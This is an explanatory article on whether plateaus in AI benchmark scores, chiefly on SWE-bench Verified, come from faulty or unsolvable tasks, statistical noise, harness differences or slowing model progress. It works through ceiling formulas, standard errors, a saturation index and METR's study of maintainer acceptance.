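# Benchmark plateaus: telling unsolvable tasks from slowing AI progress

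## Two explanations for a score that stops rising

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Each task is a question or problem that a model either passes or fails, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it passes. The best score on a new benchmark usually starts low and climbs as developers release better models. Sometimes it then plateaus, meaning that it rises much more slowly than before while still well short of 100 percent.

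A benchmark score may stop rising because models are improving more slowly, or because many of the remaining tasks are broken. A broken task has a wrong answer in its key or a test that rejects correct work, so no model could pass it. People who forecast AI progress from benchmark scores need to know which explanation is right, because only a real slowdown should lower their forecasts.

### A test with twenty wrong answers in its key

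Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Each wrong answer in the key is a label error. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores only 80, because the grader marks its answers against the key. The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest average score a model could expect if it did every task correctly, which here is 80. The other 20 points are the irreducible error, the part of the score that a model cannot gain by becoming more capable.

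A single score can still be above the ceiling, such as 83 on a test whose ceiling is 80. The model may make the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer key or, on a multiple-choice question, guess the option that the key wrongly marks as correct. It may also have seen the key in its training data, which researchers call contamination.

Suppose four models are released one after another and score 60, 72, 77 and 79. The meaning of those scores depends on how many answers in the key are wrong. The table shows how many questions with a correct key each model missed, assuming no model matches a wrong answer in the key by luck.

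| Score | Missed, if 20 keys are wrong | Missed, if 10 keys are wrong | Missed, if no key is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 of 80 | 30 of 90 | 40 of 100 |
| 72 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 90 | 28 of 100 |
| 77 | 3 of 80 | 13 of 90 | 23 of 100 |
| 79 | 1 of 80 | 11 of 90 | 21 of 100 |

If 20 questions have wrong answer keys, each model misses fewer than half as many good questions as the one before it, and progress isn't slowing. If every key is correct, the number of misses falls by 30 percent, then 18, then 9, which looks very much like progress running out. If ten keys are wrong, progress is slowing, but less than the raw scores suggest. The scores are the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires examining the questions or other evidence about the models.

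A faulty task is one whose prompt, answer key, tests or environment is wrong, so that the score does not reflect whether the model did the work. Some faults raise scores. For example, a test may be so loose that it accepts bad answers, which raises the scores of weak models but doesn't change the highest score a model can reach. An unsolvable task is a faulty task that a model can pass only by luck or by having seen the expected answer, even if its solution is correct. Only unsolvable tasks produce the kind of plateau in the example.

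### How SWE-bench Verified works

One such dispute arose over SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task starts from a real issue, typically a bug report, that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An AI agent (a language model that works in steps and can edit files) receives the text of the issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem.

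OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. The first set failed before the original developers made their fix and passed afterwards, so passing it shows that the agent has dealt with the issue. The second set passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the agent has not broken something else. The agent gets credit for a task only if its edit passes both sets.

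A pass therefore means that a patch passes the tests, and a project's maintainers may want more than that. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers judged whether they would accept such patches. They approved even the reference solutions, which always pass the automatic grader, in only 68 percent of cases. This gap affects how a high score should be interpreted, but it doesn't lower the highest possible score, because the automatic grader alone decides the score.

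Tests that are too strict do lower the score. OpenAI gave an example from the original SWE-bench, the larger collection from which the 500 tasks come. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that one function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether he was missing something. An agent first has to work out whether this is a bug. If it decides that it is and makes the setting work, it still fails, because the hidden test checks for a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact wording the developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task "nearly impossible", and it is hard to see how an agent could pass it without having seen the developers' fix.

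OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench tried to remove tasks like that one in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI hired 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the original benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: an issue description too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated either fault 2 or 3, or flagged another major problem.

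OpenAI reports that annotators flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. The whole procedure removed 68.3 percent, leaving about 540 tasks. To make the final set of 500, OpenAI included as many of the harder tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. Most of the final tasks are short. The annotators thought that 196 of them would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

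GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of that year, scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33.2 percent on the new one with the best openly available set-up. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each group of tasks of similar difficulty. This is what one would expect if the removed tasks had lowered scores because they were broken rather than because they were hard.

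### The argument from the fitted limits

The same suspicion came up again when scores on the cleaned benchmark began to flatten. In August 2025, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, compared the best SWE-bench score with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The best score was about 75 percent, and it had to reach 85 percent by the end of that month to stay on the scenario's trend. The comparison is fair only if a good enough model could have scored 85 percent, which requires that at most 15 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

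Another LessWrong commenter, who writes as p.b., tried to get at that share from the scores themselves. The comment's exact date is uncertain, as is the remark that prompted it, and p.b. did not name the four rankings of models whose scores went into the analysis. The method is clear enough, though. For each ranking, p.b. fitted two S-shaped curves to the trend of the percentage scores. One was a logistic curve, which can be written

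score(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, m is the date at which the curve is halfway up, k sets how steep it is, and L is its upper limit. The other was a Gaussian cumulative curve, the S-shape that one gets by adding up a bell curve from left to right, also multiplied by a limit L. Somebody who assumes that every task is solvable would set L to 100 percent. p.b. left it free, so that the fitting procedure picked whichever limit best matched the scores. The resulting L is the curve's asymptote, the level that it approaches but never passes.

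All the fits levelled off below 80 percent. p.b. had been looking for evidence of an irreducible error, but thought it more likely that the models were improving more slowly and that this had lowered the fitted limits. If unsolvable tasks were the explanation, they would make up more than a fifth of the total, and p.b. considered an error rate above 20 percent "clearly way too high".

The same reasoning was meant to apply to time horizons as well as percentages. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To look for a plateau in this measure, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a logistic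 curve to METR's time horizons, with the upper limit estimated from the data. It notes that it is unclear whether progress will plateau.

Set out in steps, p.b.'s argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On four rankings, S-shaped curves with a free upper limit level off below 80 percent.
2. If the models were improving at a steady pace, the fitted limit would lie close to the benchmark's ceiling.
3. A ceiling below 80 percent would mean that more than 20 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.
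4. The share of unsolvable tasks is in fact much smaller than that.
5. Nothing else, apart from unsolvable tasks and slower improvement, has flattened the scores.
6. Therefore the models are improving more slowly.

The fifth step is not in the comment, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The third step mostly restates the definition of a ceiling. That leaves three things to test: whether the fitted limits are reliable, whether the estimate of faulty tasks is right, and whether a third explanation fits the scores just as well.

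#### Whether the fitted limits are reliable

A fitted limit is an extrapolation to a part of the curve that no model has reached yet, and it depends on the assumption that steady improvement would follow the chosen shape. (p.b. gave a reason to expect a Gaussian curve, and proposed using departures from it to test whether progress had slowed.) Every fit came out below 80, but the fits could easily share an error, because successive models from the same few developers probably appear in all four rankings and the two types of curve have much the same shape. How reliable the fits are depends on how far up the curve the scores had already climbed.

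#### Whether the estimate of faulty tasks is right

p.b. offered no figure for the true error rate. One came up in the same discussion, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI: its review of the benchmark, by Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had found evidence of an error rate between 5 and 10 percent. On a benchmark of 500 tasks this comes to between 25 and 50 faulty ones, where a ceiling below 80 percent requires more than 100. If the review was right, an excellent model should be able to reach 90 or 95 percent, and the fitted limits fell short of that by at least ten points.

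OpenAI's screening lends the low figure some support, because an unfair task survived only if all three annotators let it through. But the screening alone is not a good reason to rule out an error rate of 20 percent, which would mean about 108 faulty tasks among the 540 survivors. The annotators started with so many faulty tasks that a fairly low miss rate could have left that many. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they removed were faulty, they would have missed only 8 or 9 percent of the faulty tasks. OpenAI itself thought the filter overzealous, so perhaps only half of the removed tasks were faulty, in which case the miss rate would be about 16 percent. Misses on that scale do not seem far-fetched, since the annotators were not necessarily experts in the code they were judging.

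A faulty task can still be solvable. GPT-4o's two scores imply, by rough arithmetic, that it passed about 8 percent of the tasks the annotators threw out. Subtracting a review's error rate from 100 percent therefore doesn't necessarily give the highest possible score. Epoch AI's figure also covers only SWE-bench Verified. If p.b.'s four rankings included other benchmarks, the figure doesn't show how many tasks in those benchmarks were faulty.

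#### Whether a third explanation fits

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions during a test. The harness can affect the score more than the model does. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of the original benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-4's scores ranged from 2.7 percent with an early harness to 28.3 percent with a better one. If a leaderboard keeps a weak harness for long enough, its scores may stop rising because the harness limits newer models, even though the tasks are sound and the models are improving.

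What a ranking includes can also change. The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple agents with elaborate systems that make several attempts at a task and review their own work. Its maintainers run a separate comparison in which every model gets the same minimal harness, but they warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of that harness are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks on its own equipment and, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Such a change can make scores jump, and a curve fitted across the jump will mix improvement in the harness with improvement in the models. A leaderboard's best score can also stop rising because the developers of the strongest models stop submitting to it, even if the models keep improving.

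## Checking that the plateau is real

When the best scores on a benchmark stay similar for a while, the first thing to check is whether they have really stopped rising. Scores vary by chance, and lists of best scores often mix results that people obtained in different ways. Both can make progress look slower or faster than it was.

### How much a score varies by chance

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample of the many bug reports that could have gone into such a test. On another 500 of the same kind, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a score s (as a fraction) on n tasks, it is

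SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A score of 80 percent on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 76.5 to 83.5 percent. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

Part of this error comes from the agent, which may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this by running three open-weight models ten times in each of several set-ups on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model's output the same every time. The researchers conclude that a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be only noise.

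One of the three models, Mistral's Devstral-2, averaged 63.5 percent with the simpler of two harnesses. The formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points at that level, but the model's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Most of the error therefore comes from the choice of tasks. Devstral-2 passed about 49 percent of the tasks in all five attempts and about 24 percent in none, so the result can change between runs on roughly a quarter of the tasks. All three models scored well below 80 percent, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models.

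Which error matters depends on the question. An estimate of how well a model fixes bugs in general has the full error of 1.8 points. But the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified is a property of these particular 500 tasks, so only variation between runs matters when comparing a score with it. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but not the error from the choice of tasks.

Record scores can also mislead because the highest of many scores is often a lucky one. Suppose ten developers each test an equally good model once, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points above the models' true average. A slightly better model may then fail to beat the record, leaving it unchanged even though models have improved.

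### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose one model scores 80 percent on 500 tasks and another scores 77 percent on a different 500. The standard error of the difference is √(1.79² + 1.88²), or about 2.6 points. The 3-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

If both models attempt the same 500 tasks, the comparison is more precise. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, and this shared effect mostly cancels out when one subtracts one score from the other. Only the tasks on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. If the first model alone passes b tasks and the second alone passes c, then

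SE of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

In the example, the models pass 400 and 385 tasks. If they disagree on 45 tasks, then only the first model passes 30 of those and only the second passes the other 15. The standard error falls to 1.3 points, so the same 3-point gap is now 2.2 standard errors, which counts as a real difference by the usual standard. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 169 tasks, and the standard error would be 2.6 points again.

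This calculation requires both models' results on each task. Developers often publish only overall scores, which aren't enough.

### The best scores up to November 2025

The table gives some of the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified between its release and November 2025, with the harness or settings behind each.

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Harness and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2 | Agentless, an openly available harness |
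| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 or 70.2 | The higher score is with a custom harness |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9 | OpenAI's own run, on 477 of the 500 tasks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | Anthropic's own run |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9 | OpenAI's figure, for a model specialised in coding |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | Anthropic's own run, average of five trials, no extended thinking |

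The last score comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the average was 80.6 percent, a difference well within the noise.

Developers produced most of these scores themselves, and the information needed to compare them is incomplete. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists rival models' scores on SWE-bench Verified without naming the harness used for each. It gives more detail for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic notes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score came from a different harness and hosting environment, and that it couldn't reproduce the result because the model was not publicly available.

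In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. Opus 4.5 had already reached 80.9 percent in November, so the whole rise came in roughly the first half of that period, and the record then did not change for about three months. OpenAI audited the tasks to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset.

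Chance alone does not explain the slower rise. The best score in the table rose by almost 42 points between August 2024 and August 2025, or about 21 points per half-year, and then by 6 points in the next half-year. The standard error of that last increase is about 2.7 points, even ignoring the precision gained by testing models on the same tasks. A 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 1 to 11 points, and 11 points is only about half the earlier pace.

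The slowdown looks milder when measured by the failure rate. The share of tasks that the best model failed fell from 66.8 to 25.1 percent over the first year, a relative reduction of about 39 percent per half-year. The relative reduction in the following half-year was 24 percent.

### How mixed scores create or hide a plateau

The size of the slowdown also depends on which scores go into the record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two scores that lead to opposite conclusions about the year after its release.

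| Score used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rise, February to August 2025 | Rise, August 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 62.3 | 12.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 70.2 | 4.7 points | 6.0 points |

Progress halved over this period if we use the lower score, but did not slow at all if we use the higher one. The two rows differ only in the first model's harness. A list of scores that uses the most elaborate harness for older models and a plain one for newer models will tend to show a plateau, and the opposite mixture can hide one.

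Harnesses don't help every model equally. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2 and a smaller model, DeepSWE-preview, with two harnesses. On nano-agent, a minimal harness that they wrote themselves, Devstral-2 scored 63.5 percent and DeepSWE-preview 31.4. On R2E-Gym, the harness that DeepSWE's developers had used to train it, the scores were about 34.9 and 34.4. The gap between the models was 32 points on nano-agent but almost disappeared on R2E-Gym, so using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

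Scores from developers and from independent testers can be just as far apart. DeepSeek reported 57.6 percent for its model R1-0528 with the Agentless harness, while Brand and Denain measured 33 percent with their own tools. They found that some models often called the tools incorrectly, which made the whole attempt fail. If a ranking switches from developers' scores to independent ones, a gap this large could cancel out a year of progress on the chart. The opposite switch could produce a steep rise even if the models stayed the same.

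Smaller differences in procedure matter once the leading scores are only a few points apart:

- **The tasks.** OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and 74.9 percent of those is about 357. On all 500 tasks the score would have been 71.5 percent if GPT-5 had failed the other 23, and 76.1 percent if it had passed them. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same month, scored 74.5 percent, so the published figures do not settle which of the two was ahead. The true effect was probably smaller than these limits. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page estimates that leaving out the 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.
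- **The effort setting.** Users of Claude Opus 4.5 can choose how much work the model puts into a task. According to Anthropic, it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at the highest. A tester who used only medium effort would have recorded no progress between September and November 2025.
- **The computers.** On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic traced many failures to tasks that ran out of memory. After it raised the limits, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.7 percent, up from the 54.2 that Google had reported.

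The best remedy is to rerun old and new models on the same set-up. Epoch AI did this for key models after upgrading its harness in February 2026. The upgrade raised scores significantly, and Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out all results from before it. The remaining scores are easier to compare, but the chart omits any older model that Epoch AI did not rerun.

### An index of how close the top models are

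Another sign of a stalled benchmark is that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (ICML, 2026) looked for this in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call it stagnated.

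MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is an example of saturation, as the top five models all score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The leading models are just as hard to separate on LiveBench, a regularly updated mix of questions, but they score about 79 percent, which the study calls stagnation. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides about the study, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

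To measure how tightly the top models cluster, the study compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the difference

SE of the difference = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the effective number of tasks. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The study labels values from 0.7 up to 0.9 high and values of 0.9 or more very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have a high or very high index, and 14 of those are very high.

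The result depends heavily on m. By default, the study sets m to the square root of n, the number of tasks, although one would expect it to use n itself. A benchmark of 500 tasks then counts as if it had about 22. Suppose the best of five models scores 80.9 percent on 500 tasks and the fifth scores 77.9. The 3-point gap between them equals 15 tasks out of 500, but less than one task out of 22.

| | Default (m = √500, about 22.4) | Full test size (m = 500) |
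|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 12.1 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| Index | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

The top five scores in Anthropic's November 2025 table were slightly more spread out, from 76.2 to 80.9 percent. Their index is high (0.86) by default but low (0.04) with the full test size.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest ones would have such small standard errors that hardly any gap between models would count as noise. When they used the full n for m instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent kept their label. Since a larger m lowers the index whenever there is any gap, the count of 29 could only stay the same or shrink.

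The full n may not give the right answer either. The formula treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, which overstates the noise. With the 1.3-point error from the earlier paired example, a 3-point gap would give an index below 0.01, which is very low. Comparing the best and worst of five models has the opposite effect, because it selects a large gap. If five equally good models had independent errors, R would typically be about 1.6 by chance alone, giving an index of about 0.07. The index is more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether the models on any one of them really differ.

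### Why the index does not reveal the cause

The study's definition of saturation requires a ceiling, but reliable estimates of ceilings are rare, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. The top model is then at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 99 percent or 40 percent, and the index measures only how close the other models' scores are to the top score.

Two benchmarks of 500 tasks could each have top-five scores between 77.9 and 80.9 percent for different reasons. On the first, 19 percent of the tasks are unsolvable and the models pass nearly all the rest. On the second, every task is sound but the models have stopped improving. The index would be the same for both because it is calculated only from two scores and the number of tasks. The study lists model limitations, noise and faults in the benchmark among the possible causes of stagnation.

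The formula doesn't contain any dates either. If five developers have nearly equal scores, the index will be high even while all of them improve quickly. It can also be low during a plateau if one model is far ahead and nobody, including its own developer, beats it.

Of the 60 benchmarks, the 40 with documented quality problems, such as label errors or contamination, are saturated more often than the other 20. They are also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9, so developers have had more time to catch up with one another and critics more time to find faults. Age could therefore explain the difference, though faulty tasks may also hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues don't claim to know which causes which.

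Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, goes further and infers a cause from the index. On most writing benchmarks the top scores are well below the maximum, and all but one of these benchmarks have a high index. Majumdar takes this as a sign that the best answer depends on matters of taste that no prompt could settle. That may be true of writing, but the same cluster of scores could also come from inconsistent graders, or from models that share weaknesses because their developers trained them in similar ways.

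## How faulty tasks limit the highest possible score

When the leading models all score about 80 percent, one possible cause is that most of the tasks they still fail are faulty. Whether that is plausible depends on how many faulty tasks it would take. In the earlier 100-question example, no model passed a question with a wrong key. In practice, models do pass some faulty tasks, so the calculation must also include how often they pass them.

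### The formula for the ceiling

Let e be the share of tasks that are faulty, and g the share of those faulty tasks that a fully able model passes anyway. The model passes all the sound tasks, which make up 1 − e of the benchmark, and gains another e × g from the faulty ones:

ceiling = (1 − e) + eg = 1 − e(1 − g)

If 20 percent of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, the highest possible score is 80 percent for a model that passes none of the faulty tasks and 85 percent for one that passes a quarter of them.

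Real models also fail some sound tasks. For a model that misses a share m of them, the expected score is

s = (1 − e)(1 − m) + eg

and solving for e gives the share of faulty tasks that would explain a plateau at the score s:

e = (1 − m − s) / (1 − m − g)

The table gives this share for four plateaus.

| Sound tasks missed (m) | Faulty tasks passed (g) | Plateau at 70% | at 75% | at 80% | at 90% |
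|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| 0% | 25% | 40% | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| 0% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 0% | 26% | 21% | 16% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% | 36% | 29% | 21% | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 56% | 44% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 31% | 23% | 15% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |

p.b.'s claim that a limit below 80 percent needs more than 20 percent of the tasks to be unsolvable corresponds to the first row. If models pass half of the faulty tasks, a plateau at 80 percent needs twice as many faults. If they also miss some sound tasks, it needs fewer, but then the faults explain only part of the plateau. With m at 5 percent and g at zero, for example, 16 percent of the tasks would be faulty and the models could still gain about 4 points by getting better.

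The formula can also be used to estimate how many sound tasks a model fails. If Brand and Denain's error rate of 5 to 10 percent is right and models pass none of the faulty tasks, a model that scores 80 percent is failing between 11 and 16 percent of the sound ones, which would leave a lot of room for improvement.

Faulty tasks reduce measured progress even when scores are far below the ceiling. If a model's failure rate on sound tasks falls from 10 to 5 percent, its score rises 5 points on a benchmark with no faulty tasks. The gain is only 4 points if a fifth of the tasks are faulty and the model passes no more of them than before.

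A single value of g also hides large differences between faults. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks are faulty. A fully able model passes 40 of them 10 percent of the time and 30 of them half the time, and it always passes the last 30 because their tests are too lenient. On average it loses 36 tasks in the first group, 15 in the second and none in the third, so the ceiling is 89.8 percent even though a fifth of the benchmark is faulty.

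### How each kind of fault moves the score

Faults are common in tests of AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) checked ten popular tests. In seven, whether an agent could solve a task did not reliably depend on its ability, and in seven, the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Such faults can overstate or understate agents' performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

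| Fault | Result for a fully able model | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Almost always fails | Lowers it |
| Ambiguous question | Passes if it picks the reading the grader expects | Lowers it somewhat |
| Prompt that omits a requirement | Passes only if it guesses the requirement | Lowers it |
| Test that demands one implementation | Passes only if it happens to choose that implementation | Lowers it |
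| Broken environment | Fails always, or in some runs | Lowers it for testers with that set-up |
| Test that is too lenient | Passes | None, but weaker models score too high |

#### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used a group of language models to find likely label errors in existing language datasets. Correcting these errors raised the models' reported scores significantly, which suggests that many of their apparent mistakes were due to incorrect labels.

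On multiple-choice questions, an error in the answer key can even favour weak models. A model that chooses at random among four options picks the one wrongly marked as correct a quarter of the time, while a model that gives the right answer never does.

An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer, but the grader accepts only some of them. The wording may also suggest an answer that the grader rejects. Brand and Denain found a SWE-bench task whose description suggests a type of warning that the developers did not use in their fix.

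Where people have labelled the same items several times, their disagreements give an estimate of the ceiling. *Label Convergence* (2024) did this for LVIS, a collection of images for testing whether programs can find objects. It put the highest achievable result between 62.6 and 67.5, and the best programs of the time were already near the top of that range. (These figures are mean average precision, which is not a percentage of tasks passed, so they are not comparable with a SWE-bench score.)

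Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applied two estimators to GoEmotions, a set of online comments that people labelled by emotion. The best model in its comparison had an error of 38 percent. About 39 percent of that error was irreducible according to the more conservative estimator, and all of it was according to the other.

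#### Tests that are too strict or too broad

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives pylint-4551 as an example of a task with an over-strict test. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code and also draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes programmers write to state what kind of value something is, such as text.

The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the hidden tests import by name but the issue never mentions. A model can make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an error before it checks anything.

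The tests in sympy-18199 are too broad. One function in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue in the prompt is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers fixed this along with two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Their changes also made the function work when p is not prime, which the prompt doesn't mention. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the problem in the prompt correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

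Among the tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5 percent had over-strict tests and 18.8 percent had over-broad ones. OpenAI chose tasks that one of its models often failed, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark.

An overly broad test checks for something the prompt doesn't ask for. This is the same fault as a prompt that omits a requirement, because either narrowing the test or adding the requirement to the prompt would fix it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, therefore replaced the label "wide tests" with "underspecified prompts".

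A model may still pass such a task if it has memorized the original fix. In django-14725, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the prompt does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later version of Django had this parameter. Such contamination raises g even when the model has not improved at coding.

#### Broken environments

Some tests fail whatever the model writes because their software environment is set up incorrectly. OpenAI mentions differences in operating system and Python version. These faults may affect only some testers. Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its SWE-bench runs. If it counted them as failures, its highest possible score would be 3.2 percentage points lower than that of a tester who can run all 500.

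#### Tests that are too lenient

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere and still pass.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often wrong patches pass a benchmark's tests. They had language models write additional tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and then writing tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed (about 20 percent). The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

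In one of the tasks, a program sends a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test uses only a text password, so 25 patches passed it without converting other values, such as numbers, to text. Those patches failed the new test.

Some of the 2,184 rejections may be unfair. Yu and colleagues looked for new tests that were tied too closely to the developers' own fix and rewrote them, but they used language models for this as well. Any such tests that remained would reject good patches and lower the highest possible score. Brand and Denain warn that added tests can make a task harder or even impossible if only the original fix passes them.

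Lenient tests can make progress look slower than it is. If a weak model gets credit for a half-finished fix, a later model that completes the fix scores no higher on that task.

A benchmark's error rate can include tasks with lenient tests, which don't lower the highest possible score because correct solutions still pass. Reviewers marked 34.1 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks as broken, but for tasks making up 9.4 percent of the benchmark, their most common complaint was a lenient test. Excluding those leaves about 25 percent that could lower the highest possible score.

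### A ceiling measured at 68 percent

Any grader that sometimes rejects good work lowers the highest possible score. METR measured this limit in its study of whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. The limit it measured applies only to the maintainers' decisions.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and decided whether to accept each one or request changes. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

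The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their official code. Each patch got one new review, and the maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47, or 68 percent. A model whose patches were as good as these would probably score about 68 percent, and a model that wrote better ones might score higher.

Most of the rejected human patches were nearly acceptable. The maintainers also rated how complete each patch was, as a percentage of the work needed for an acceptable one, and about 85 percent of the human patches scored 80 percent or more. If METR had set the pass mark at 80 percent on that rating, the ceiling would have been about 85 percent, with the same patches and the same reviewers.

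#### Why METR divides by 68 percent

METR divides the percentage of a model's patches that maintainers accept by the human baseline, the 68 percent of human patches they accept. A model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34 / 0.68 = 50 percent. Without this adjustment, a model as good as the human developers would appear to fail almost a third of the time. The automatic grader accepts all the human patches, so its scores stay the same.

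Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows what the division assumes. They wrote it for language models that grade other models, but the algebra holds for any grader that sorts work into good and bad. Let θ be the true share of good patches, q₁ the chance that the grader accepts a good one, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. The expected score p is then

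p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

which gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If q₀ is 1, meaning the grader never accepts a bad patch, this becomes θ = p / q₁, which is METR's division. If the maintainers accepted one bad patch in ten, the model with 34 percent would have a true share of 41 percent rather than 50. METR reduced this risk by counting every patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected, and a small check largely supported that choice. But the maintainers could still have accepted a bad patch that passed the tests.

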